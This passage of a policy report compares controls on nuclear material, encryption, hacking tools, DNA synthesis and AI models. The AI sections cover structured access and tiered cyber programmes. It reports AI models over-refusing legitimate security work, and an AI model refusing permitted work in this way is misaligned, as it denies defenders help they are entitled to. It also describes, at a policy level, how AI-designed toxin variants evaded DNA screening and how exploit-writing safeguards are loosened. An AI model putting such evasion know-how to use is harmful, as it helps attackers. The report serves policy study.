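The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, offer another reason why bombs have spread slowly. Building one takes *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. They argue that if designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them back would have to go through something like the original process of invention.

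Their newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes how the first designers underestimated this work. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing a bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Even with Fuchs's description, Soviet scientists took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

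Livermore may be the clearest case, because its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written. According to Dennis, a historian of science, the new laboratory's first two tests, in the 1950s, failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Inexperience was only part of the reason, because the designers had also chosen unfamiliar materials and methods.

The four-year Soviet delay reflects more than the time needed to acquire tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country ruined by war took a massive effort. They also say that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa did this to some extent.

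Dennis accepts that the skill matters but thinks that lacking it makes a programme slower and more expensive without stopping it. He also points out that what counts as tacit knowledge changes. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, a laboratory often depended on one technician who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built that skill into machines that anyone with modest training could operate. The Nth Country Experiment is further evidence that newcomers can recover some of the knowledge, though only the part needed to design a weapon on paper.

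Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that the loss of skill is one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, and that a country would also have to take apart the network of materials, institutions and ideas that supports its weapons. This seems more realistic than relying on the loss of skill, since a country that kept its enrichment plants could train new designers.

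### A. Q. Khan's network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found ways around the export controls. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. He had access to designs for its centrifuges, the spinning machines used for enrichment. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of designs and the names of parts suppliers, and later led the country's enrichment programme.

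Export officials looked mainly for complete systems and obviously nuclear equipment. Khan's buyers ordered separate components and materials, many of which also had ordinary industrial uses, and some European firms were eager to sell. When governments added an item to the export control list, the buyers could look for a less finished version or a supplier in another country. Front companies hid who the customer was.

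From the late 1980s Khan and his associates also sold the technology to customers including Iran, North Korea and Libya. For Libya, the network had centrifuge parts made in a Malaysian factory and shipped them through Dubai, so that much of the trade never passed through a country with strict controls. In October 2003, American and British intelligence agencies had a German ship carrying such parts diverted to an Italian port. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him the next day.

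Khan's network shows how much damage one insider can do by taking designs, suppliers' names and experience with him, but also how much else a buyer needs. Dennis, relying here on news reports, writes that China apparently gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but that this did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. He also doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete system Khan had promised. Libya got the equipment despite export controls, but still had no bomb after years of buying.

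The UN Security Council responded in 2004 by requiring every state to control exports of such technology. Before that, the network could choose whichever country had the weakest laws.

### Is compute the new uranium?

For AI, the nearest equivalent to fissile material is *compute*, the advanced chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. According to Hatz's review, Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. Baker thinks an agreement on AI could be about as easy to verify as past nuclear agreements if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the verification methods in advance.

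The comparison is weaker than it first appears, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect. A more serious difference is that nuclear technology has no counterpart to the release of a trained model's weights. A developer that gives away weights still has them, and the recipient can make any number of copies, whereas a government that gives away enriched uranium has less of it left, and the recipient can build only a limited number of bombs. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution (2025)* likewise contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once released.

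Fuchs gave the Soviet Union instructions, but it still had to build an industry to follow them. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would have the finished product. They would need computers to run it, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. They would also need little of the tacit knowledge that went into making it. In this respect, a model is like the laboratory machines that replaced Dennis's skilled technician.

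Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang nevertheless take nuclear policy as a model in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). To keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other malicious users, they propose tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that such people could misuse, and building in technical safeguards. To manage competition between states, they want rival powers to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any such project.

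The policy researcher Helen Toner shares their fear of AI-assisted attacks but rejects the remedy. She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that developers keep finding ways to reach any given level of ability with less computing power. A model that can help a novice make a dangerous germ may at first require one of the world's largest data centres, but later versions will need much less. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

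Toner says that nuclear technology has fortunately not developed in this way. That is true of the amount of material a bomb needs, but less true of enrichment. Centrifuges use much less electricity than 1940s methods and are easier to hide, which is partly why Khan had technology to sell. The nuclear regime survived this change because centrifuges remained difficult to make and operate.

Toner still supports short delays, because they lengthen what she calls the *adaptation buffer*, the time between the most advanced models gaining a capability and widely available models matching it. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare for many people having a dangerous capability, for example by stockpiling protective equipment or helping power companies improve their security. She admits the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. Although chip controls can't stop someone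 from running eight chips in a basement, she thinks they might limit how many developers can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed to train the most advanced models.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military force. They say it was at least somewhat enforceable only because enriched uranium is so hard to obtain. They see no such bottleneck in AI, where the main techniques are widely known. They argue that governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even public access to capable hosted ones to enforce AI nonproliferation strictly, and might end up deciding what research people can publish. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still undo the effort. They would rather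 spend the money on making hospitals, power grids and other likely targets harder to attack.

Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite these differences. People designing AI policy can learn from failed nuclear policies, and the plans of 1946 show that governments once seriously considered giving up control of a powerful technology. Some recent AI proposals follow the NPT in offering countries benefits in return for accepting restrictions. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", for example, countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together withhold essential supplies from states that refused to join. The promise of shared benefits could give governments a reason to cooperate that export controls alone do not. It would have less influence on a terrorist or lone attacker, who is not a party to any treaty and may need only one copy of the weights.

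## What happened when encryption, hacking tools and dangerous biology were restricted?

A government that controls fissile material can stop people from building a nuclear bomb even after the design is public. Encryption programs, hacking tools and the genetic sequences of dangerous germs are mostly information, so there is often no scarce material to withhold. Governments, companies and scientists have still tried to reserve all three for trusted users, and they sometimes kept control longer than one might expect.

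### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War its main users were soldiers, spies and diplomats, and the United States classed it as a munition. Hecker's *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations* (1999) describes how encryption exports fell under the same rules as guns, tanks and warplanes until 1996, when the Clinton administration moved them to the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods. Exporters still needed permission to sell strong encryption abroad.

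The government decided whom to trust mainly by where they lived. Americans and Canadians could use any encryption. Foreign banks and the overseas offices of American companies could often get strong products under licence. Most other foreigners got a weakened version. From 1992, American companies could fairly easily export software with keys of up to 40 bits, each bit being a 0 or a 1. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all.

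In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It worked on only one 56-bit method of encryption, but its speed gives an idea of what the limits meant:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
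| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

The Netscape web browser came with 128-bit encryption for Americans and 40-bit encryption for foreigners. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a message from the foreign version in eight days, using idle time on his colleagues' computers.

By then anyone abroad who really wanted strong encryption could get it for free. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Someone put it on the internet, and people overseas were soon using it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for nearly three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. When a later version came out, volunteers in Europe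 scanned thousands of printed pages and turned them back into software.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled in his favour, treating the controls on source code as a system of licensing speech before publication. The court soon withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Other courts were divided. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the outcome generally depended on whether a court saw encryption software as mainly expression or mainly a working device.

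The government also tried letting everyone have strong encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt it. Under a plan announced in 1993, users would buy devices containing the Clipper chip. Two federal agencies would each hold half of a spare key and release it to investigators with legal authority. Criminals and foreigners had little reason to buy a device that American officials could unlock, and few private customers wanted one either.

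Commercial pressure probably did as much as the courts to end the controls. Researchers at George Washington University and their colleagues counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping the technology from anyone. In January 2000, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), the government let companies export any encryption product to foreign firms and individuals without a licence. They could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. Most products still needed a one-time review, and exports to states that supported terrorism remained banned.

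### Did the feared harms follow?

In 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told the Senate that strong encryption without spare keys would "devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism." American courts have collected figures on encrypted wiretaps since 2001. For more than a decade they recorded no case in which encryption stopped the police from reading what they had intercepted. In 2012, when judges authorised nearly 3,400 wiretaps, there were four such cases.

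These figures understate the problem, because investigators rarely ask for a wiretap they expect to be useless. It also grew in the 2010s, when phones and messaging apps began encrypting data by default. Many police forces now say they can't read evidence they have a warrant for. They have found other ways to get evidence. In 2020, French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and read millions of messages.

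Some of the harm Freeh predicted did arrive, but later and on a smaller scale. Keeping the export controls probably would not have prevented it, since criminals inside the United States could always use strong encryption legally. Encryption also brought large benefits. Online shopping and banking depend on it, and in December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks, the US government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials to use encrypted messaging.

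The weakened products also stayed in use after the policy ended. In 2015, 15 years after the controls were lifted, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade encryption because nobody had updated all the software written to comply with the controls. This put the sites' visitors at risk, including Americans.

### The NSA loses EternalBlue

Far fewer people had access to EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) trusted only people with security clearances to use the program. The agency kept the flaw secret and used it for spying, reportedly for more than five years.

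In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen NSA hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established who its members were or how they got the tools. That month the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had held clearances throughout the roughly 20 years he had been taking secret material home. Prosecutors never accused him of passing anything to the group.

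The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

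WannaCry spread among computers that lacked Microsoft's patch, so the NSA's warning to Microsoft must have protected many others. If the agency had given that warning five years earlier, EternalBlue would have been very little use to a thief by 2017. But the agency would have lost whatever it learned by using the tool. Outsiders can't weigh that loss because the intelligence is secret.

Rivals may be able to copy a hacking tool without stealing it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group was using variants of NSA tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. If so, the NSA exposed its tools to copying by using them, and vetting its own staff would not have prevented that.

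### Pegasus and its approved customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything. The company says it sells only to vetted government agencies for use against terrorism and serious crime. Israel's defence ministry must also approve the exports.

Customers continue to depend on NSO after the sale. Phone makers and app developers keep repairing the flaws that Pegasus uses, so NSO has to keep finding new ones. According to Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026), NSO's chief executive confirmed in court that the company looks for ways into phones beyond WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. NSO can also cut a customer off, which the NSA could not do to people who copied its tools. According to court documents, NSO has cut off ten customers for abuse.

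Approved customers abused Pegasus anyway. Between June 2020 and November 2021, someone used it at least 226 times against the journalist Carlos Dada and colleagues at the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, according to Knight Institute figures that Smalley (2026) cites in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*. The attacks became more frequent in the days before El Faro published major investigations. El Salvador's government has denied responsibility, and the journalists wanted a court to make NSO name the customer. In 2019, WhatsApp discovered that Pegasus had been used against about 1,400 of its users. Infosecurity Magazine's *WhatsApp Discovers NSO Group-Linked Spearphishing Attempts* says the targets included human rights activists, journalists and diplomats.

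These were failures in choosing and supervising customers, since the software apparently worked as intended for the people who had bought it. A government can regard its critics as a security threat, or claim to, and NSO earns money from the customers it is supposed to police. The company has said it can't watch customers' operations as they happen and investigates after complaints, but people whose phones show no sign of an attack are unlikely to complain.

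In 2018 Israeli prosecutors charged a former NSO employee with stealing the company's code and trying to sell it for $50 million. The intended buyer had alerted NSO. In 2024 Google reported that hackers linked to the Russian government had used methods identical or strikingly similar to some that NSO and another spyware company had used earlier. Google did not know how the hackers got them.

### Taking NSO to court

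WhatsApp sued NSO in California in 2019. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) records that the court ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024 and that a jury awarded damages in 2025. The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million, as Singh (2026) reports in *Meta declares war on Israeli spyware firm*. In October 2025 she also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO had warned her that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. NSO appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

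In June 2026 Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Meta said it had disrupted NSO-linked attempts to lure people into clicking malicious links and had removed test accounts NSO had set up on WhatsApp. Hamilton refused on 16 October. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, explains that WhatsApp had relied on one investigator, who connected 23 new accounts with NSO but gave few details of how he knew, because WhatsApp feared the details would help spyware companies avoid detection. Hamilton called this "a calculated risk" and found the evidence insufficient. Dreid (2026), in *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking*, reports that Hamilton also refused because the order stopped NSO from creating new accounts but did not clearly forbid it to use existing ones.

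The refusal leaves open whether NSO obeyed the order, but it shows how hard it is to punish abuse when revealing the evidence would help the abuser avoid detection. The same problem led Apple to drop its own case against NSO in 2024. On 30 September 2026, another federal judge in California dismissed the El Faro journalists' case against NSO for lack of jurisdiction. The Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* says the journalists intend to appeal.

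The United States put more direct pressure on NSO in 2021 by adding it to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to the company. Neither the listing nor the lawsuits gave the people whose phones NSO's customers had searched any say in who NSO sold to.

### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security testers use to imitate an attacker inside a client's network. Criminals want much the same things from it. Fortra, the American company that has owned the program since 2020, checks its buyers, but "cracked" copies run without a valid licence. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes how criminals got pirated copies from illegal marketplaces.

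Microsoft says that hackers attacked Ireland's public health service with a cracked copy in 2021, forcing the organisation of more than 100,000 people offline. It also says that hackers used such copies over two years to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

Fortra couldn't recall the copies. But criminals control Cobalt Strike through computers on the internet, and the companies that host those computers can shut them down. In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share information about attacks, obtained an American court order against this infrastructure and began getting it taken down. In 2024 police in several countries joined a similar operation. Fortra says investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them.

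Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. The partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains, and the average time between finding an illegal copy and taking it offline had fallen to less than two weeks worldwide. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only the copies it can see. Some criminals may have hidden their copies better or switched to other testing tools, several of which are free. Microsoft had already reported attackers switching in 2022. Attacks could therefore have fallen by much less than 80 per cent. Even so, the effort probably forced criminals to spend more time and money, which is worthwhile when each attack does limited damage.

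Governments have also tried to control the export of hacking tools, which created some problems for defenders. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of about 40 countries, agreed to restrict exports of software connected with hacking. The US Commerce Department's first draft rule, in 2015, could have required researchers to get a licence before telling a foreign software maker about a flaw in its product. Security companies and researchers protested, and in 2017 Wassenaar members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks.

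### Two papers about bird flu

In 2011 scientists faced a similar choice about the bird flu virus H5N1. It seldom infects people, but it had killed nearly 60 per cent of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered a virus containing H5N1 genes so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic and which genetic changes to look for in birds. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

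The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, read both papers before publication. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government would find a way to pass those details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them.

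Nobody had worked out how to choose these people. The details were also circulating already, since Fouchier had spoken about his results at a conference and colleagues and reviewers had read the manuscripts. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a small group, mostly flu researchers and officials. The majority favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to decide quickly who should receive the missing sections.

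The advisory board met again in March to consider revised versions, and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. It reasoned that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the findings could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had been arranged to favour publication. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent *Science* the final version, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

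The research was paused for longer than the papers were held back. In January 2012, 39 flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments of this kind to give governments time to discuss them, and it lasted a year. The pause delayed work that might have helped with surveillance or vaccines, but it also gave American officials time to write stricter rules for funding the experiments.

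There is no public evidence that anyone has used either paper to cause an outbreak. This doesn't prove that publishing them was safe, because very few people may both want to start a pandemic and be able to repeat the work. Making such a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory and a good deal of practical skill, so reading a paper isn't enough. The case against publication was that the skill might become more common, and by then nobody could withdraw the instructions.

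### Asking a company to make DNA

A biologist who needs a gene usually sends its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it back. Horvitz calls this step a "choke point" in *The Paraphrase Project*. A person who has a toxin's sequence on a computer may still need someone else to turn it into a molecule.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains how companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids can check orders and customers. They compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and examine close matches. They also check who the customer is, whether the institution is real, and whether the stated purpose makes sense. Many of the largest companies have done this voluntarily since they formed a consortium in 2009. These checks would not have hindered whoever sent the anthrax letters of 2001, because the sender already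 had the spores.

Companies' checks on orders have large gaps. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 had supplied them. The pieces were harmless on their own, and turning them into a live virus would have required considerable skill.

AI has created another gap in screening, because software that designs proteins can rewrite a known toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape stays much the same. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to design variants of the poison ricin for a workshop. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that nearly all the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening at four companies.

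Wittmann, Horvitz and their colleagues kept this secret and spent ten months working with screening companies on repairs. Their full study, published in *Science* in October 2025, covered 72 harmful proteins and about 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The existing tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. After the repairs, they missed about 3 per cent. The whole study took place on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been poisonous. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design software might not be good enough to make a protein that both works and gets past the repaired tools.

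### A paper with vetted readers

Wittmann's team then faced the same problem as the bird flu researchers in 2011. Publishing the full details could help an attacker, but leaving them out would keep other scientists from checking the work. *The Tech* reports that *Science* first rejected the paper because it was too vague to reproduce.

The team published the main findings and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation in Geneva. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how access works. Applicants give IBBIS their name, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the request is legitimate. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The programme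 provides for releasing material once it is no longer risky and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the programme running.

This arrangement resembles the one the American government tried and failed to set up for the bird flu papers. It had some advantages over that attempt, because few people had seen the data and the companies had installed repairs before the paper came out. IBBIS can refuse a stranger, but it can't recall data from an approved scientist who breaks the agreement. A capable group could also try to produce similar data, since the researchers used open-source design software. The restriction probably delays misuse and makes it harder for less skilled people, which may be all the team intended.

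In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether four repaired tools could still recognise the redesigned proteins when a customer ordered the DNA in short pieces. Two did so reliably with pieces of only 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. But the team expects tools that look for familiar sequences to become less effective as design software improves, and tools that predict what an unfamiliar sequence does are not ready for use. The team thinks that when the pieces are short, a company would probably also need to consider the customer and other orders.

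### Screening rules in 2026

The companies' checks remain voluntary in much of the world. A 2024 American framework was meant to make federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen orders. It asked companies to detect dangerous sequences of 200 nucleotides or more and, by October 2026, those of 50 or more. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed that deadline, and Wittmann and colleagues were still using the 2024 version as their standard in July 2026.

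*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* records that Britain, New Zealand and the European Union have also put forward guidance or legislation. A bill in the US Congress would allow but not require the government to set up a system to detect customers who split a suspicious order among several companies. Without such a system, each company sees only its own part of the order.

Screening DNA orders costs money, and companies that don't do it can charge less and deliver faster. Experts must examine the orders the software flags, most of which come from legitimate scientists. Customers at well-known universities are the easiest to check, so a small start-up or a laboratory in a poor country may wait longer for the same DNA. These burdens are modest compared with banning the research, and a rule that bound every company would at least remove the commercial reason to skip the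 checks.

### When the controller still has something to withhold

Control generally lasted longer where users had to keep returning to the supplier. Once PGP was on the internet, anyone with a copy needed nothing further from Zimmermann or the American government. Likewise, the NSA kept EternalBlue to itself for years but could not regain control once others had copies. NSO's customers, by contrast, still need the company to find new flaws. A DNA company decides on each order separately and can improve its screening for all later orders, much as the provider of a hosted AI model can repair its safeguards for every user.

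A company can keep some control over software after it has been pirated, as Fortra did with Cobalt Strike. The pirated copies needed computers on the internet, which Fortra did not own but could ask others to shut down. There may be no similar way to stop people who run an open-weight AI model on their own machines.

The encryption controls show that a restriction can stay in force for years while protecting very little. For most of a decade, large companies such as Netscape obeyed the law and shipped products with weak encryption abroad, because they had offices, shareholders and government contracts at risk. The rules therefore mainly affected ordinary foreign customers, who used whatever came with their browser, and did least to stop anyone with a strong reason to look for PGP.

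Control is also of limited use if whoever holds it chooses badly. NSO could refuse or end a sale, which probably gave it more power over its users than anyone else had in these cases, and journalists still found Pegasus on their phones. DNA companies have a better record, perhaps because they gain less from a suspicious order. A sale of Pegasus can be worth millions of dollars, while a short piece of DNA costs little and a DNA company that supplied an attacker could lose its whole business.

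These cases differ in too many ways to show exactly how much the physical step or continuing service mattered. Far more people wanted private email than wanted a ferret virus, which alone could explain why PGP spread faster. The advantage of a physical step can also shrink. Some laboratories now own benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA, so they don't have to order those pieces from a company. Manufacturers could build screening into the machines and require them to connect to a server before they run. If they don't, DNA companies will no longer be able to check a sequence before someone makes it.

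## How do AI companies limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users?

AI developers first tried to restrict models by withholding the weights or giving them only to approved people. More recently, several have kept control much as a DNA company does, by running their most capable models on their own computers and deciding what each customer may do with them.

### From GPT-2 to LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had trained and published their own copy. The staged release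 gave people nine months to prepare, but it did not limit the full model to trustworthy users, since everyone eventually got it.

In 2020 OpenAI began hosting its GPT-3 model and letting approved customers send it requests. Toby Shevlane named this approach *structured access* in 2022. The developer lets people use an AI system through controlled interactions but prevents them from copying or altering it.

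Meta tried vetting users without hosting the model itself. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a set of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers under a noncommercial licence. It considered applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not recall the ones people had already downloaded. That July it let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

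A single recipient was enough to make LLaMA's weights public, so Meta may have judged nearly all its applicants correctly. The leak is good evidence that vetting can't contain weights once many people have them, but it doesn't show that LLaMA was dangerous. The model was weak by today's standards, and no known catastrophe followed.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and separate programs called classifiers watched for suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that such safeguards also obstruct honest security work. Under the pilot, users who verified their identity would face fewer restrictions. Individuals could do this with a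 photo of a government identity document, which a company called Persona processed, according to the programmer Willison (2026).

In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for the highest tiers. OpenAI had trained it to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code.

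By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differed using two requests. The first was to write an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of a flaw, for a publicly known vulnerability. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program to check for the flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. The version for verified defenders refused, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group could use, built the attack and tried it on a test service.

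A model can't tell from a web address whether the user has permission to attack the site. OpenAI therefore has to rely on the user's promise, and on being able to identify and cut off anyone who breaks it.

In May OpenAI also launched Daybreak, a wider security initiative built on Trusted Access for Cyber (Turner, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*). Since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters on hacking requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained specially for security work. OpenAI made the change after many defenders complained of refusals, according to *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026).

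OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as getting around a login system or chaining several exploits together. The results are in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
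| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refused nearly all of these requests. A provider can switch a filter off for one account, but refusals learned in training are part of the model, so OpenAI had to train a separate model without them. Daybreak Blue may still help a great deal with more routine defensive work, which this test did not cover.

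### Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, and first gave access to organisations it considered important to defend. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in credits to find and repair flaws.

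In June, Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including companies in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic said at the time that general release would need much stronger safeguards against misuse. It said it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had.

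A separate Cyber Verification Program loosened the filters on Anthropic's less dangerous models. The public version of one of these, Claude Opus 5, could look for flaws in source code but not write exploits or carry out *penetration tests* (authorised attempts to break into a system). SecurityWeek reports that when a request triggered the filters, Anthropic's apps passed it to an older model.

On 6 October Anthropic combined the two programmes and divided access into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

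| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

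Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier. Anthropic reviews new applications for that tier together with the US government.

### A small firm applies

A small penetration-testing firm applies for Red Team Access through an administrator, who proves their identity with official photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. If it lacks a recognised accreditation or a similar credential, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and publish information about its services. It also needs a recent contract, test report or client reference, with confidential details removed.

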